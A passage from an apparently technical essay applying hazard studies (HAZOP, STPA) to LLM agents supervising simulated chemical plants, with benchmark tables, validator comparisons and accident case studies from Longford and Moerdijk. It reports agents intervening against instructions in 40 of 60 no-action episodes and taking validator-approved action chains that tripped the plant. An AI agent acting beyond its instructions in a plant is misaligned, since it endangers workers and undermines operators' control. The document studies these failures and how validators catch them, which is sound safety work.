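| Supervisor | Trips in 39 episodes | Unneeded intervention, of 15 episodes | Correct final diagnosis, of 39 | Mean production, m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
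| Basic controllers only | 15 | 0 | – | 754 |
| All advanced loops on | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Nine-rule script | 0 | 4 | 3 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 26 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 27 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 25 | 1,058 |

The models did far better than the basic controllers, but conventional control with all its loops on did better than any of the models. It never tripped or intervened needlessly, and it made 6% more product than the best of them. The script also avoided every trip. In a separate test without language models, Alhazmi responded to a range of disturbances by switching on the same pressure-related loops, which kept the plant running in every case. Avoiding a trip in this simulator therefore takes very little reasoning, since engineers have already built the loops that prevent it and the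 agent only has to turn them on.

The models were much better than the script at naming the cause of a disturbance. Even so, the high-effort Sonnet configuration got its first diagnosis right in only 10 of 39 episodes, and it reached a correct diagnosis and kept it in 22.

The most common failure was intervening when no action was needed. Across the four model configurations, the agents acted in 40 of the 60 episodes that called for no action. They had been instructed to leave self-correcting disturbances alone, and they had an exact forecast of what would happen over the next six hours if they did nothing. The plant still kept running in 39 of those 40 episodes.

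### Three trips and one wrong product

All three trips happened because of the liquid level in the stripper.

Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort caused one of these failures. The scenario combined a shift in feed composition with a rise in the production target to 30 m³ an hour, and the model diagnosed a sticking valve. It turned on the pressure-related loops at 2.0 hours, then changed vessel-level setpoints four times, and turned on the composition loops only at 4.6 hours. The levels swung, and the stripper tripped on high level at 11.6 hours. At high effort, with the same noise, the model identified the composition problem, turned on the composition loops first, at 3.6 hours, and cut production in stages, and the run lasted the full 48 hours.

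GLM-5.2 caused the other two trips. One began with random variation in the feed, which the basic controllers handle without help. Reactor pressure was close to normal, but GLM-5.2 diagnosed several faults at once and took five actions between 4.0 and 9.6 hours. It switched on both sets of loops, cut production by a quarter, and moved the reactor and pressure setpoints. The stripper drained and tripped on low level at 16.5 hours.

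The other GLM-5.2 trip came during a change of product grade with a varying feed. The model diagnosed the feed problem correctly and turned on the composition loops at 6.02 hours. Half an hour later it wrongly changed its diagnosis to the loss of a feed. It then made setpoint changes that overfilled the stripper at 22.0 hours.

Every action the agents carried out in these runs had passed the validator. The validator compared each proposal with fixed limits. For changes to setpoints and control loops, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the action, and rejected any action that would cause a trip or bring one forward. In the run that drained the stripper, the last action came 6.9 hours before the trip, so even a perfect six-hour forecast would have ended before it. The agent could have requested a forecast of up to 12 hours, which would have been long enough. The validator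 required a minimum margin for reactor pressure and temperature but not for vessel levels.

Alhazmi then repeated the 39 high-effort Sonnet episodes without the six-hour simulation, and again without any validator. The plant kept running in all of them. This configuration had never tripped the plant before, and the validator had refused only three of its 468 decisions, for steps that were slightly too large. Removing the validator made no difference here, but Alhazmi tried it only on this configuration, so the result doesn't show what would happen to GLM-5.2 without one.

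One failure involved no trip. The plant had to reduce the share of component G in its product from 54% to 40%. In all three runs the agent did nothing, and the product stayed 13.6 mol% off target. The agent's summary of the plant listed the target and the measured value separately, but gave safety limits as margins and times to the limit. Alhazmi added one field with the difference between target and measurement. With the same model and instructions, the agent then switched on the composition loops in all three runs, and the error fell to 0.2 mol%.

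All of this evidence comes from one simulated plant, with no faulty sensors and no human operators for comparison. The forecasts started from the plant's exact state and included the disturbance under way, which would be impossible in a real plant, so an agent in practice would have worse information. Three trips are also too few to rank the models, and whether anyone should use such counts as frequencies is a separate question.

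### OperAItor's 500 runs

Vyas and Mercangöz were mainly interested in which kind of validator works. Their 20 scenarios draw on ten faults, such as a stopped pump, a restricted vent valve or a leaking drum. Ten scenarios have one fault, seven have two and three have three. Without an agent, the plant stops in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

They compared five ways of checking an agent's plan:

- No validation: the agent's first executable plan goes ahead.
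- Judge: a second call to the same language model reviews the plan.
- Simulation: a copy of the plant runs the plan for 30 minutes. If no plan cures the fault, the software may still choose the best one that improves on doing nothing.
- Rules: fixed checks cover the evidence, the hazard, the agent's authority and the plant's procedures.
- Rules and simulation: a plan that passes the rules must also get through a 30-minute simulation without crossing a trip limit or losing too much margin.

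The agents used four small language models. GPT-5 nano went through all the scenarios twice. In one series, it could make a new decision every five minutes for as long as the monitoring software detected a fault. In the other, it made a decision when a fault appeared and decided again only if there was a new urgent alarm or pump failure. The other three models also worked this way. Each entry below, except the totals, is the number of plant stops in 20 runs.

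| Model | None | Judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Total of 100 runs | 43 | 46 | 38 | 32 | 36 |

The judge made things worse in two rows and better in one. In the series with repeated decisions, it let through some plans that led to trips and refused others that might have helped. The judge is the same model that wrote the plan, so it may well make the same mistake twice. It also works from a written description and does not calculate what the plant will do.

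The rules helped Llama most. In all four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without validation. With the rules, it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record the agent has to fill in, and the feedback when it gets the record wrong, may have helped the small model produce a usable command, so the benefit may not have come from filtering out bad plans.

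Each combination of model, validator and scenario ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops in a row may be chance. The set-ups also differ in how the agent plans and what happens after a refusal. The figures are reasonable grounds for distrusting a small model used as a judge, but they are not enough to rank the other validators. Much stronger models were also available by the time the study appeared.

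### The leaking drum

In the best-described mistake, GPT-5 nano, running without validation, lowered the reflux drum's level setpoint. The leak started at 10 minutes, and the drum reached its low-level trip at about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 minutes without an agent.

The leak takes 100 kmol an hour from the drum. As the level falls, the controller cuts the distillate flow, which is normally 73.2 kmol an hour. With that flow at zero, the drum loses only 26.8 kmol an hour. Starting from 28 kmol, halfway between the two trips, the drum would reach the lower trip in 39 minutes. After the agent lowers the setpoint, however, the level is no longer too low, so the controller keeps withdrawing distillate. If it did so at the normal rate, the drum would lose 100 kmol an hour and trip after about 10 minutes. The simulated times, 36 and 13 minutes after the start of the leak, lie between these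 extremes.

Vyas and Mercangöz count the early trip as a failure, but more liquid leaks out if the plant keeps running. About 22 kmol escapes before the early trip, and about 60 kmol before the later one. In a run that counts as a success, the plant runs until the simulator removes the leak at about 56 minutes, and 77 kmol, or about 4.5 tonnes, of flammable liquid escapes. The agent's move was still wrong, and the trip does not seal the drum. But a team with the right statement of intent would probably record the "successful" runs as failures too, under "no shutdown".

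A different mistake took much longer to develop. When the reactor's hydrogen valve lost most of its capacity, GPT-5 nano repeatedly cut throughput and changed the pressure setpoint in two runs, one without validation and one with the judge. Without an agent, the plant would have tripped at 178 minutes. With the agent, it kept running until a low level in the reflux drum, in another part of the plant, tripped it at about 237 minutes in one run and 246 in the other. The valve fault had ended most of an hour earlier.

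Vyas and Mercangöz also retested six failed scenarios, giving the agent more information about control loops and plant behaviour, and tried a larger model, GPT-5 mini. In several trials, both models still proposed more reflux while the drum was draining, even though reflux is liquid pumped out of that drum.

In four further scenarios, the condenser loses most of its cooling, and none of the single actions tested could keep the plant within its limits. The problem is the agent's limited options more than its judgement. An ordinary HAZOP of the condenser would cover this loss of cooling under "less cooling", and the team could then ask whether any command available to the agent would still help.

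### What the paused clock hides

The simulated plant pauses while the agent decides, so it can't show failures caused by slow decisions. After the reflux pump stops, the plant trips in 6.9 minutes if nobody acts. Mistral 7B with the simulation validator took an average of 6.75 minutes per decision. If the simulation had kept running during the decision, the command to start the spare pump could have arrived at about the same time as the trip, or after it.

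The same researchers had already tested a language model on equipment that kept running while the model made decisions. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), the model controlled two small heaters on a laboratory bench, with a fan cooling one of them. Its decisions took 34 seconds on average, compared with 12 seconds in a simulation that paused while it decided. The heaters kept following the previous command while the model revised its answer, so the new readings did not match its predictions and it needed more attempts, which delayed the decision further.

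### Matching failures to guide words

Another simulation adds two simple mistakes. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could recover a small mixing plant from faults such as a weak pump or a clogged pipe. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. When the main pump was degraded, GPT-4o-mini chose all the right equipment but often started the main pump as well. When a sensor was faulty, it sometimes sent liquid through a bypass although the normal route was usable. Neither model left out a device it needed.

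The table below uses the stages from the earlier worksheet and adds the validator as a separate stage. "Found" means one guide word at one stage leads to the failure and its main consequence. "Only if linked" means a team would raise the deviation but would have to follow its effects into another node to see the full consequence. "Missed" means each step looks acceptable when the team studies it separately.

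| Observed failure | Stage and guide word | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act in 40 of 60 episodes that need no action | Plan, as well as | Found |
| Agent does nothing while the product is 13.6 mol% off target | Plan, no | Found |
| Agent lowers the setpoint of a leaking drum | Plan, reverse | Found |
| Llama leaves the spare pump off after a pump failure | Plan, no | Found |
| GPT-4o-mini starts a degraded pump along with the right equipment | Plan, as well as | Found |
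| GPT-4o-mini uses a bypass when the normal route works | Plan, other than | Found |
| Judge accepts a harmful plan or refuses a useful one | Validate, other than | Found |
| Heaters warm up while the model is still deciding | Act, late | Found |
| Agent mistakes a composition upset for a sticking valve; stripper overfills | Diagnose, other than | Only if linked |
| Agent drops a correct diagnosis; stripper overfills | Diagnose, intermittent | Only if linked |
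| Agent asks for more reflux while the drum drains | Plan, more | Only if linked |
| Five permitted actions together drain the stripper | None for the series | Missed |
| Repeated throughput and pressure changes empty the drum after the fault has gone | None for the series | Missed |

Some of the "found" verdicts are generous. Llama's inaction counts as a deviation only if the team has written down a duty to start the spare. The judge gets a row only if somebody thinks to study the validator, which was not among the six original stages. For the product that stayed off target, a team would easily come up with "no action" but would probably not find the cause. An engineer asked whether the summary was complete would see both the target and the measurement in it and say yes.

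Linking nodes matters because the obvious consequence may be the wrong one. In Alhazmi's study, high reactor pressure tripped the plant in all 15 dangerous episodes when the basic controllers ran alone, but after a late switch to composition control the plant tripped on the stripper level instead. Going by the first result, a team considering the late switch would write down "high reactor pressure", check the safeguards against it and miss the stripper level. The reflux mistake also crosses a boundary between nodes, because the agent changes the reflux through a temperature setpoint at the top of the column, but the liquid comes from the drum.

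The repeated throughput cuts would have been harder to find. Vyas and Mercangöz ran the plant steadily at 70% and 85% of normal throughput when they collected data on normal operation, so a team that examined a single cut would have had good reason to accept it.

### Why sequences escape

HAZOP teams do consider sequences of a kind when they trace the consequences of a deviation. But such a sequence has one starting point, and the plant and its safeguards largely determine what follows, whereas an agent keeps making new choices. The UK Ministry of Defence lists as a disadvantage that HAZOP concentrates on single failures and does not cover all combinations of events. For combinations, the ministry suggests more detailed techniques such as fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

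A HAZOP can also examine a procedure step by step, but only if someone has written the steps down beforehand. This would work for the four prepared procedures that Alhazmi's agent can start, but not for the order in which the agent combines them with setpoint changes, because that order does not exist until the agent chooses it.

The number of possible orders grows very quickly. The nine setpoints that Alhazmi's agent can move and the seven basic guide words, without those for time and order, give 9 × 7 = 63 single deviations, which a team could discuss in a few sessions. If any of the 63 can occur at each of five steps, the number of sequences is

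63⁵ = 992,436,543

or about a billion. At one minute each, without a break, the discussion would last almost 1,900 years. Five steps is not an extreme assumption either, since GLM-5.2 took five actions before the stripper drained, and the agent may make up to 12 decisions in an episode.

The calculation is crude. It includes many sequences that make no physical sense or are equivalent to others, but it ignores the size and timing of each move. It also treats every step as a deviation, whereas every step that drained the stripper was a permitted action. Counting permitted actions may be more useful. The agent can raise or lower nine setpoints, switch on two sets of loops and start four procedures, which makes 24 choices. Five choices in a row give 24⁵, or about 8 million sequences. A hundred simulators, each running one sequence a second, would finish them in less than a day, but only for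 one disturbance, one size of setpoint change and one choice of timing. Simulation can therefore cover much more than a meeting can, but not everything.

Instead of working forwards through the sequences, a team can start from the stripper's level trips and ask which combinations of permitted moves would drain or overfill the vessel. All three of Alhazmi's trips ended there, and a plant has far fewer vessels than its agent has possible plans. The team could then limit the agent's combined effect on each level, or require forecasts long enough to show slow changes. This approach is close to fault tree analysis and requires a good model of how the vessels affect one another.

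Blocking the first action in a sequence may be enough. A HAZOP would miss the five actions as a series but would find the unneeded intervention that started it. Alhazmi proposes a gate that refuses any action while the forecast shows the plant staying within its limits and targets without intervention. In the episode with random feed variation, this gate should have stopped GLM-5.2 at its first action, so nobody would have needed to foresee the effects of the next four. For the abandoned diagnosis, Alhazmi suggests requiring the agent to keep a verified diagnosis until new measurements contradict it.

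In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios, a conservative version of the gate reduced the share of operating time that the agent managed without handing over to an operator from 100% to 41%. The gate also does not address the vent valve failure, where the agent had a good reason to act but then kept going.

### How much of this is hindsight?

Hindsight probably accounts for a good deal of any match between such a study and the failures seen in simulated plants. A guide word like "other than" fits almost any mistake once it has been described. The analyst also chooses the stages. IEC 61882 describes the choice of which properties to examine as partly subjective, and anyone who knows that the judge failed will naturally give the validator a row in the worksheet.

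A real team would also have discarded some of the deviations that matched the failures. The Ministry of Defence describes the team as looking for the causes and consequences of each credible deviation. Engineers who had never worked with a language model might not have thought it credible that an agent would lower the setpoint of a leaking drum, or give up a correct diagnosis after half an hour. They could have raised either deviation, found no sensible cause and moved on to the next one.

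One list of expected failures predates the OperAItor results. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) covered three kinds of recovery task. For an agent that chooses operating modes, they expected wrong routes, mismatched equipment and invented names. For one that changes setpoints, they expected targets that the plant cannot reach, valves already at their limit and slow recovery. For an agent that does both, their main worry was confusion between stages.

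The entries on wrong routes and mismatched equipment describe what GPT-4o-mini did in the mixing plant, but the same group ran that study and may have had its results in mind. The list has no clear entry for a setpoint moved in the wrong direction, an agent that does nothing, an agent that acts without need, or an action that drains a neighbouring vessel. These were among the failures that mattered most later in the year. The guide words "reverse", "no" and "as well as" would have prompted questions about the first three. This is some evidence that going through the guide words mechanically adds something to expert judgement, but it is weak because the list covers only the dominant failures and its compilers never claimed it was complete.

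A better test would not be hard to run. A team that has not read the results or the records of earlier runs could write its worksheet from the plant drawings and a description of the agent's interface, before anyone runs the scenarios. The comparison would have to count the predicted failures that never occurred as well as the failures that the team found. Otherwise a team could get a perfect score by listing all 132 combinations of stage, parameter and guide word. The simulation clock should keep running while the agent decides, so that "late" failures can occur. Vyas and Mercangöz have published their simulator, their agents and the records of every run, so most of the equipment for such a test already exists.

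## What did hazard studies miss in investigated accidents?

Until somebody runs such a blind test, accident investigations are the nearest substitute. A company's hazard study predates the accident, so hindsight cannot have improved it, although hindsight can still affect an investigator's view of what the study should have contained. Three accidents are relevant to whether a team can state the design intent and list the deviations from it. They happened at a batch reactor whose software nobody had studied; at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, that never had its planned HAZOP; and at a Shell plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, where designers, analysts and operators shared a mistaken belief about the chemistry.

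### The batch reactor

Trevor Kletz, one of the ICI engineers behind HAZOP, described an accident in a computer-controlled batch reactor, a vessel that makes its product one load at a time. The programmers had told the computer to leave all the controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. When a sensor signalled a low oil level in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze its outputs. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water to the condenser. The flow stayed low while the reaction sped up. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the air. The operators had meanwhile gone to look for the cause of the alarm and found that the signal was false, but by then the reaction was out of control.

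A simplified heat balance shows what was wrong with the rule. If T is the temperature of the reactor's contents and C their heat capacity, then

C dT/dt = Qr − Qc

where Qr is the heat that the reaction produces and Qc the heat that the cooling removes. Freezing the valves keeps Qc roughly constant. The temperature then stays level only if Qr is constant too, which is a fair assumption for a continuous plant in normal operation and a bad one for a reactor that has just received its catalyst.

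Kletz asked whether the manager who wanted this rule meant that the cooling water should stay steady or that the temperature should. In a steady plant both readings give the same result, so nobody has any reason to notice the difference. The design intent had been stated, but too loosely for anyone to recognise a departure from it, and holding the cooling water steady was correct under the rule as programmed.

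The team that carried out a HAZOP of this plant studied the equipment but treated the computer as a black box. It did not ask how the program would respond to each deviation at each stage of the batch. A false gearbox alarm is a nuisance for most of the batch but dangerous just after the catalyst goes in, so a worksheet with a single row for the alarm would probably have missed the problem even if the team had examined the program.

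A team studying an AI agent is more likely to overlook the ordinary code around the language model than the model itself, which is the new and worrying part. That code has to start each decision, shorten the plant summary, retry after a time-out, and respond when the validator refuses a proposal or the connection to the model fails. In the last two cases, an obvious choice is to leave the last setpoints in place. This is close to the rule in Kletz's reactor but milder, because the basic controllers keep regulating towards a frozen setpoint, whereas a frozen valve regulates nothing. But suppose an agent temporarily raises the level setpoint of the reflux drum to 40 kmol and then loses its connection. The drum will stay at that level, only minutes from a trip if the distillate pump fails, even though no software has malfunctioned.

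### Longford

Esso's gas plants at Longford were the main source of natural gas for Melbourne. On 25 September 1998, a heat exchanger in the oldest of them, Gas Plant 1, broke open. The accident killed two employees and injured eight, and customers in Victoria lost their gas supply for 9 to 19 days.

Gas Plant 1 used a light oil to absorb the heavier hydrocarbons from natural gas. Distillation columns then recovered these hydrocarbons and sent the hot oil back. On its way, the oil passed through a heat exchanger that kept the bottom of one column at about 100 °C. Overnight, cold liquid had built up in an absorber with a faulty temperature valve. By 5:51 the level was too high for the instrument to measure, and some of the liquid very probably spilled over into the oil. The hot oil pumps shut down in two stages, at 8:19 and 8:30. Cold liquid kept arriving, and in later simulations the heat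 exchanger reached −48 °C by 9:30, cold enough to make its steel brittle.

Ice formed on the pipes. The operators regarded the loss of oil flow as a production problem, tried several times to restart the pumps, and spent much of the morning on a leak in a neighbouring exchanger. At about 12:17 they seemed to have restarted the pumps. Hot oil reached the cold exchanger, which was still under pressure and fractured within ten minutes. Between 20 and 25 tonnes of hydrocarbons could escape through the break. The vapour drifted to fired heaters about 170 metres away and caught fire.

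The people around the exchangers had more than 200 years of combined experience at Longford, but neither their training nor their manual covered the danger of losing the oil flow. An earlier version of the operating instructions had required operators to isolate the oil system from the absorbers, which would have prevented the accident. That version did not include the reason for the step, which was lost when Esso standardised its procedures.

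Esso carried out HAZOPs of Gas Plant 2 and Gas Plant 3 in 1994 and of the crude oil plant in 1995. It planned one for Gas Plant 1 in 1995 and included the cost in successive budgets up to 1998, but never did the study, and the Royal Commission that investigated the accident heard no satisfactory reason why. A broader risk assessment of Gas Plant 1 in 1994 concentrated on mechanical failures and operator error, and did not use scenarios of low temperature, high level or no flow. A HAZOP team working through the guide words would have reached all three in its first few sessions.

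Opinions differ on how certain it is that a HAZOP would have found the hazard. The Royal Commission thought it inconceivable that a HAZOP would have missed contributing factors, including the effects of losing the oil. O'Meara, in *Impact of the Esso Verdicts on Engineering Practice*, draws a similar conclusion from a guilty verdict against Esso. The prosecution had argued that a competent team could be expected, beyond reasonable doubt, to identify the hazard, and the jury must have agreed. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999), an internal report by Esso's parent company found only that a detailed study "might have identified" the danger of the low temperatures.

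The Commission's view is convincing for the cooling. Applying the guide word "no" to the flow of hot oil leads to a cold exchanger, and anyone who then looked up its minimum design temperature would have seen the problem. It is less certain that a team would have gone on to consider the restart. The exchanger broke when returning hot oil stressed the cold metal, and investigators calculated that a temperature difference of about 20 °C would have been enough. A hurried team might have recorded "exchanger too cold" as a consequence and listed "restore oil flow", the step that broke it, as a safeguard.

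An agent could make the same mistake. The example duty for the reflux drum required the agent to respond to a pump failure by starting the spare or calling the operator. At Longford, restarting the pumps was probably right at 8:30 but certainly wrong at 12:17. A duty like this therefore needs a condition about the state of the equipment, such as a minimum metal temperature, and somebody has to study the process to know that the condition is necessary.

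A company could also easily end up with no HAZOP of its agent. It might buy the agent as a software upgrade, or begin with advice only and postpone the study until the agent gets more authority. It might also have a general AI risk assessment that covers data protection, cyberattacks and the accuracy of the model. Much like the 1994 assessment of Gas Plant 1, this would be a genuine assessment, but of other subjects.

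### Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014, a Shell plant at Moerdijk that made styrene monomer and propylene oxide exploded. In one of its units, liquid trickled through two reactors filled with catalyst pellets. Shell had just replaced the pellets, and the operators were circulating ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, to wet and warm the new ones before adding hydrogen.

The official investigation, the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), found that the ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, which Shell had believed impossible. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* uses the investigators' findings to explain the sequence. Too little nitrogen and an unsteady flow of ethylbenzene left some catalyst pellets dry. In the dry zones, ethylbenzene began to react with barium chromate in the catalyst, and there was not enough liquid to carry the heat away.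 The hot spots then set off a second reaction, with copper oxide, which produced gas. The reactors had too few temperature sensors to show any of this. The operators thought the unit was warming too slowly and added more heat.

At 22:16 a high liquid level in a separation vessel triggered an automatic protection that closed the outlet to the flare. Closing the outlet was meant to keep liquid out of the flare, but it also trapped the gas. At 22:48 the second reactor exploded, and the separation vessel exploded 20 seconds later. Pieces landed as far as 800 metres away, and two workers suffered burns and bruises. Leveson points out that no physical control had failed before the vessels burst.

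Shell had studied the unit three times. For the design in 1997, it chose a Desk Safety Review, although HAZOP was also available. The review examined failures during production and hydrogen treatment of the catalyst. It omitted the warming phase because Shell did not consider that phase risky. The 2000 safety report contained ten accident scenarios for the plant, but did not include a reactor explosion.

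The third study, the Reactive Hazard Assessment of 2010 and 2011, looked for dangerous reactions and so had the best chance of finding the hazard. But its method came from one for assessing environmental effects. It took no account of the conditions inside a reactor and could not handle a substance as complex as a catalyst, so the analysts had to make assumptions. They never asked whether ethylbenzene could react with the catalyst. The safety data sheet for ethylbenzene warned of violent reactions with strong oxidisers, and a standard handbook described reactions between hydrocarbons and chromium(VI) oxide, a compound present in the catalyst.

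The belief that ethylbenzene was inert went back to a laboratory test in 1977. Researchers had heated it with the catalyst of the time to 130 °C and seen no reaction. Shell then treated it as inert under all conditions, while a good deal changed around it:

| | Early test, catalyst or design value | 3 June 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between liquid and pellets | Pellets submerged | Liquid trickles over pellets |
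| Chromium(VI) in the catalyst | Below 0.2% | Up to 5% |
| Heating rate | 30 °C an hour | 50 °C an hour |
| Nitrogen flow | 475 kg an hour | About 240 kg an hour |

The last row, on nitrogen flow, is the hardest case for HAZOP. Nitrogen helps to spread the liquid over the pellets. The designers had calculated a flow of 475 kg an hour, but the operators' procedure did not mention the figure, and on the night of the accident the flow was about half that. According to the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, the unit needed 1,700 kg an hour. A HAZOP team working from the design documents would have entered 475 as the design intent, so a flow of exactly 475 would not have counted as a deviation, even though it was far less than the reactor needed. Somebody has to ask where the figure came from to find a mistake in the design intent itself.

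"Less nitrogen flow" during warming is an obvious deviation to list, and a competent engineer would have recognized that it could lead to dry pellets. But because everyone was convinced that ethylbenzene was inert, the team would probably have recorded only a consequence like uneven heating or a less effective catalyst, which would have been too mild to justify any action.

There had been a serious warning in April 2010, when the reactors of a sister plant in Nanhai, China, ran away during warming and reached more than 685 °C. The operators there suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigation blamed a leaking hydrogen valve and did not look into their suggestion. Four years later, when Shell screened the new batch of catalyst at Moerdijk for risks, the reviewers assumed from experience that its properties had not changed. The supplier's data sheet showed the higher chromium content,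 but the supplier had not pointed it out because it was within the agreed specification.

At a meeting reported by KIVI, the Dutch engineering institute, Shell technical safety engineer Marion den Hollander confirmed that the company had left the reaction out of its test programme because it considered the liquid inert. One lesson den Hollander drew was that people from outside the development team must help review the tests and the design.

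An agent will often not be such an outsider, because it will have learned about the plant from the same documents as everyone else. Designers usually want an agent to rely on the plant's own procedures and data, since this makes it less likely to make things up. At Moerdijk, an agent designed this way would have received the same false belief from several sources. The procedures treated ethylbenzene as harmless, a fault catalogue based on the earlier studies would have had no entry for a reaction during warming, and a simulation used to check the agent's plans would have had no equation for one. The agent would have proposed more heat, the simulation would have predicted a slightly warmer reactor, and the operators would have seen nothing odd in either.

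A language model could help here because it has been trained on a great deal of chemistry unrelated to the plant. If someone had given it the composition of the catalyst and the data sheet for ethylbenzene, without telling it that the combination was safe, it might well have returned a warning. It could therefore be quite a cheap outside reviewer, provided it was asked before being shown the plant's own answer. The Moerdijk documents would be a poor test of this now, because a recent model may have been trained on accounts of the accident.

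### How complete is a HAZOP?

Three accidents cannot show how often hazard studies miss something important, and neither can a larger collection of accidents. Mike Kaszniak of the US Chemical Safety Board reviewed oversights and omissions in hazard analyses that the Board had found in its investigations. Such a review is useful for learning what kinds of things teams leave out, but it covers only plants that have had accidents. It leaves out plants where a HAZOP found the hazard and the company dealt with it, so it lacks the total needed to calculate a failure rate.

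A better design compares a study that a qualified team has finished with what later happened in the plant. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes one such comparison, which Jamal and colleagues published in 2022. It covered the carbon dioxide removal section of a fertiliser plant. Before the plant started up, facilitators with decades of experience had led a HAZOP of the section, the team had added a LOPA-style analysis, and independent reviewers had looked for gaps. The study produced 436 actions but did not identify that a valve supplying seal gas had to close when the methanator, another part of the process, tripped. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

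This case is more troubling than Longford or Moerdijk because the company appears to have done nearly everything right. But it is only one plant, and researchers presumably chose it because something had gone wrong there. The 436 actions are also recommendations, not hazards, so they shouldn't be counted as 436 successes against one failure. Leveson also has an interest in the result because she devised STPA, the newer hazard method that the study compared with HAZOP.

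Pasman and Rogers report that experts judged only about 10% to 30% of the scenarios identified by HAZID, a computer program that carries out a HAZOP automatically, to be correct and useful. This figure does not measure completeness, which is the share of the real hazards that a study finds, and a program could do badly on one measure and well on the other. It also does not measure the performance of human teams. Pasman and Rogers add that nobody has organised a trial in which the various programs and an unaided team all study the same plant.

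Measuring completeness directly requires a full list of the real hazards, and if such a list existed there would be no need for the HAZOP. Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals, and their solution could be adapted. Two teams study the same plant separately. If they find n₁ and n₂ hazards, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If each team finds 40 hazards and 32 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50. Together the teams have found 48, so about two are still missing. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. At Moerdijk, two teams with the same false belief would both have missed the reaction, and their close agreement on everything else would have made the estimate look better. Two copies of one language model, or two models given the same plant documents, would be even less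 independent.

The published criticism of HAZOP is mostly qualitative. Pasman and Rogers call scenario identification an Achilles heel of risk assessment and say that many accidents followed a course the analysis had not anticipated. They cite a critical review by Paul Baybutt, a consultant on hazard analysis, who lists many weaknesses of very different kinds. Pasman and Rogers recommend continuing to learn from near misses and upsets after the study is finished. Esso and Shell both had the chance to do this. Esso's Gas Plant 1 had lost its oil circulation in a similar way on 28 August 1998, four weeks before the accident, but nobody reported or investigated it.

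### Bad studies or a limited method?

Defenders of HAZOP can fairly reply that most of these omissions came from not using it. Longford is the clearest example, because Esso knew that Gas Plant 1 needed a HAZOP and did not do one, so the accident supports using the method. The batch reactor team drew the boundary of its study in the wrong place, an error that engineers later developed computer HAZOPs to correct. At Moerdijk, Shell used a different method for the design and left out a phase of the start-up, and the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid concluded that Shell had also broken its own rules on reviewing changes. A basic laboratory test would have revealed the reaction.

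The reply is weaker for the false belief itself. Even a complete HAZOP of the warming phase would have relied on what the team already believed about the chemistry. No guide word makes a team test a belief that all its members share, and more experienced members may be less likely to question it. HAZOP probably shares this limit with other hazard methods that depend on expert knowledge. The wrong nitrogen figure is another example, because it was an error in the intent against which the team would have judged everything else.

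The fertiliser plant accident could be blamed on the method or on the team. A critic will say that an experienced team applied the method properly and still missed the hazard. A defender will say that "what if the seal gas keeps flowing after the trip?" is an ordinary HAZOP question and somebody should have asked it. But if every missed hazard is proof of a poor team, no accident could count against the method. To avoid this, the defender has to define a competent study beforehand, and by most reasonable standards this one would have qualified. The distinction matters less to a company deciding whether to let an agent move setpoints. People with limited time will carry out its HAZOP, and the study will leave out the hazards that such people tend to miss, whatever the reason.

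Failures of application and shared false beliefs need different remedies. A company can deal with failures of application by fairly ordinary means. It can put the surrounding code on the drawing, include start-up and recovery in the study, and give the agent no authority until that study is finished. For shared false beliefs, Leveson proposes that analysts record the assumptions on which safety depends and watch for changes that would make them untrue, such as a new catalyst composition.

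For Moerdijk, an entry might have read: "Ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst. Evidence: one test in 1977, up to 130 °C, with an earlier catalyst and submerged pellets." Anyone who read that in 2014 would have had good reason to order another test. A list for Alhazmi's agent could include the assumption that it leaves self-correcting disturbances alone, supported only by its written instructions. The simulator runs would have quickly shown that assumption to be false.

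## Does STPA find what HAZOP misses?

Leveson's advice to record assumptions belongs to a larger method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). An STPA analyst starts from the commands that people and software can give, whereas a HAZOP team starts from the design intent. The analyst works out when each command would be dangerous, then asks why a person or program would give it anyway. This can happen even when nothing has broken, so the method looks well suited to AI agents. Its supporters also say it finds more than HAZOP does.

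### The four steps

The analyst first lists the losses the company wants to prevent, such as deaths or a wrecked vessel, and the hazards that lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. An overfull drum is a hazard, while a failed pump is only a possible cause of one.

The second step is to draw the control structure, with a box for each controller and each thing being controlled. A controller may be a person, a program or a management team. Arrows pointing down show commands, and arrows pointing up show feedback.

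In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for four types of unsafe control action:

- The controller does not give the command when the plant needs it.
- The controller gives it when it causes a hazard.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Each entry includes the context that makes the action unsafe. For example, raising a level setpoint is usually harmless, but it is dangerous when the pump that empties the drum has stopped.

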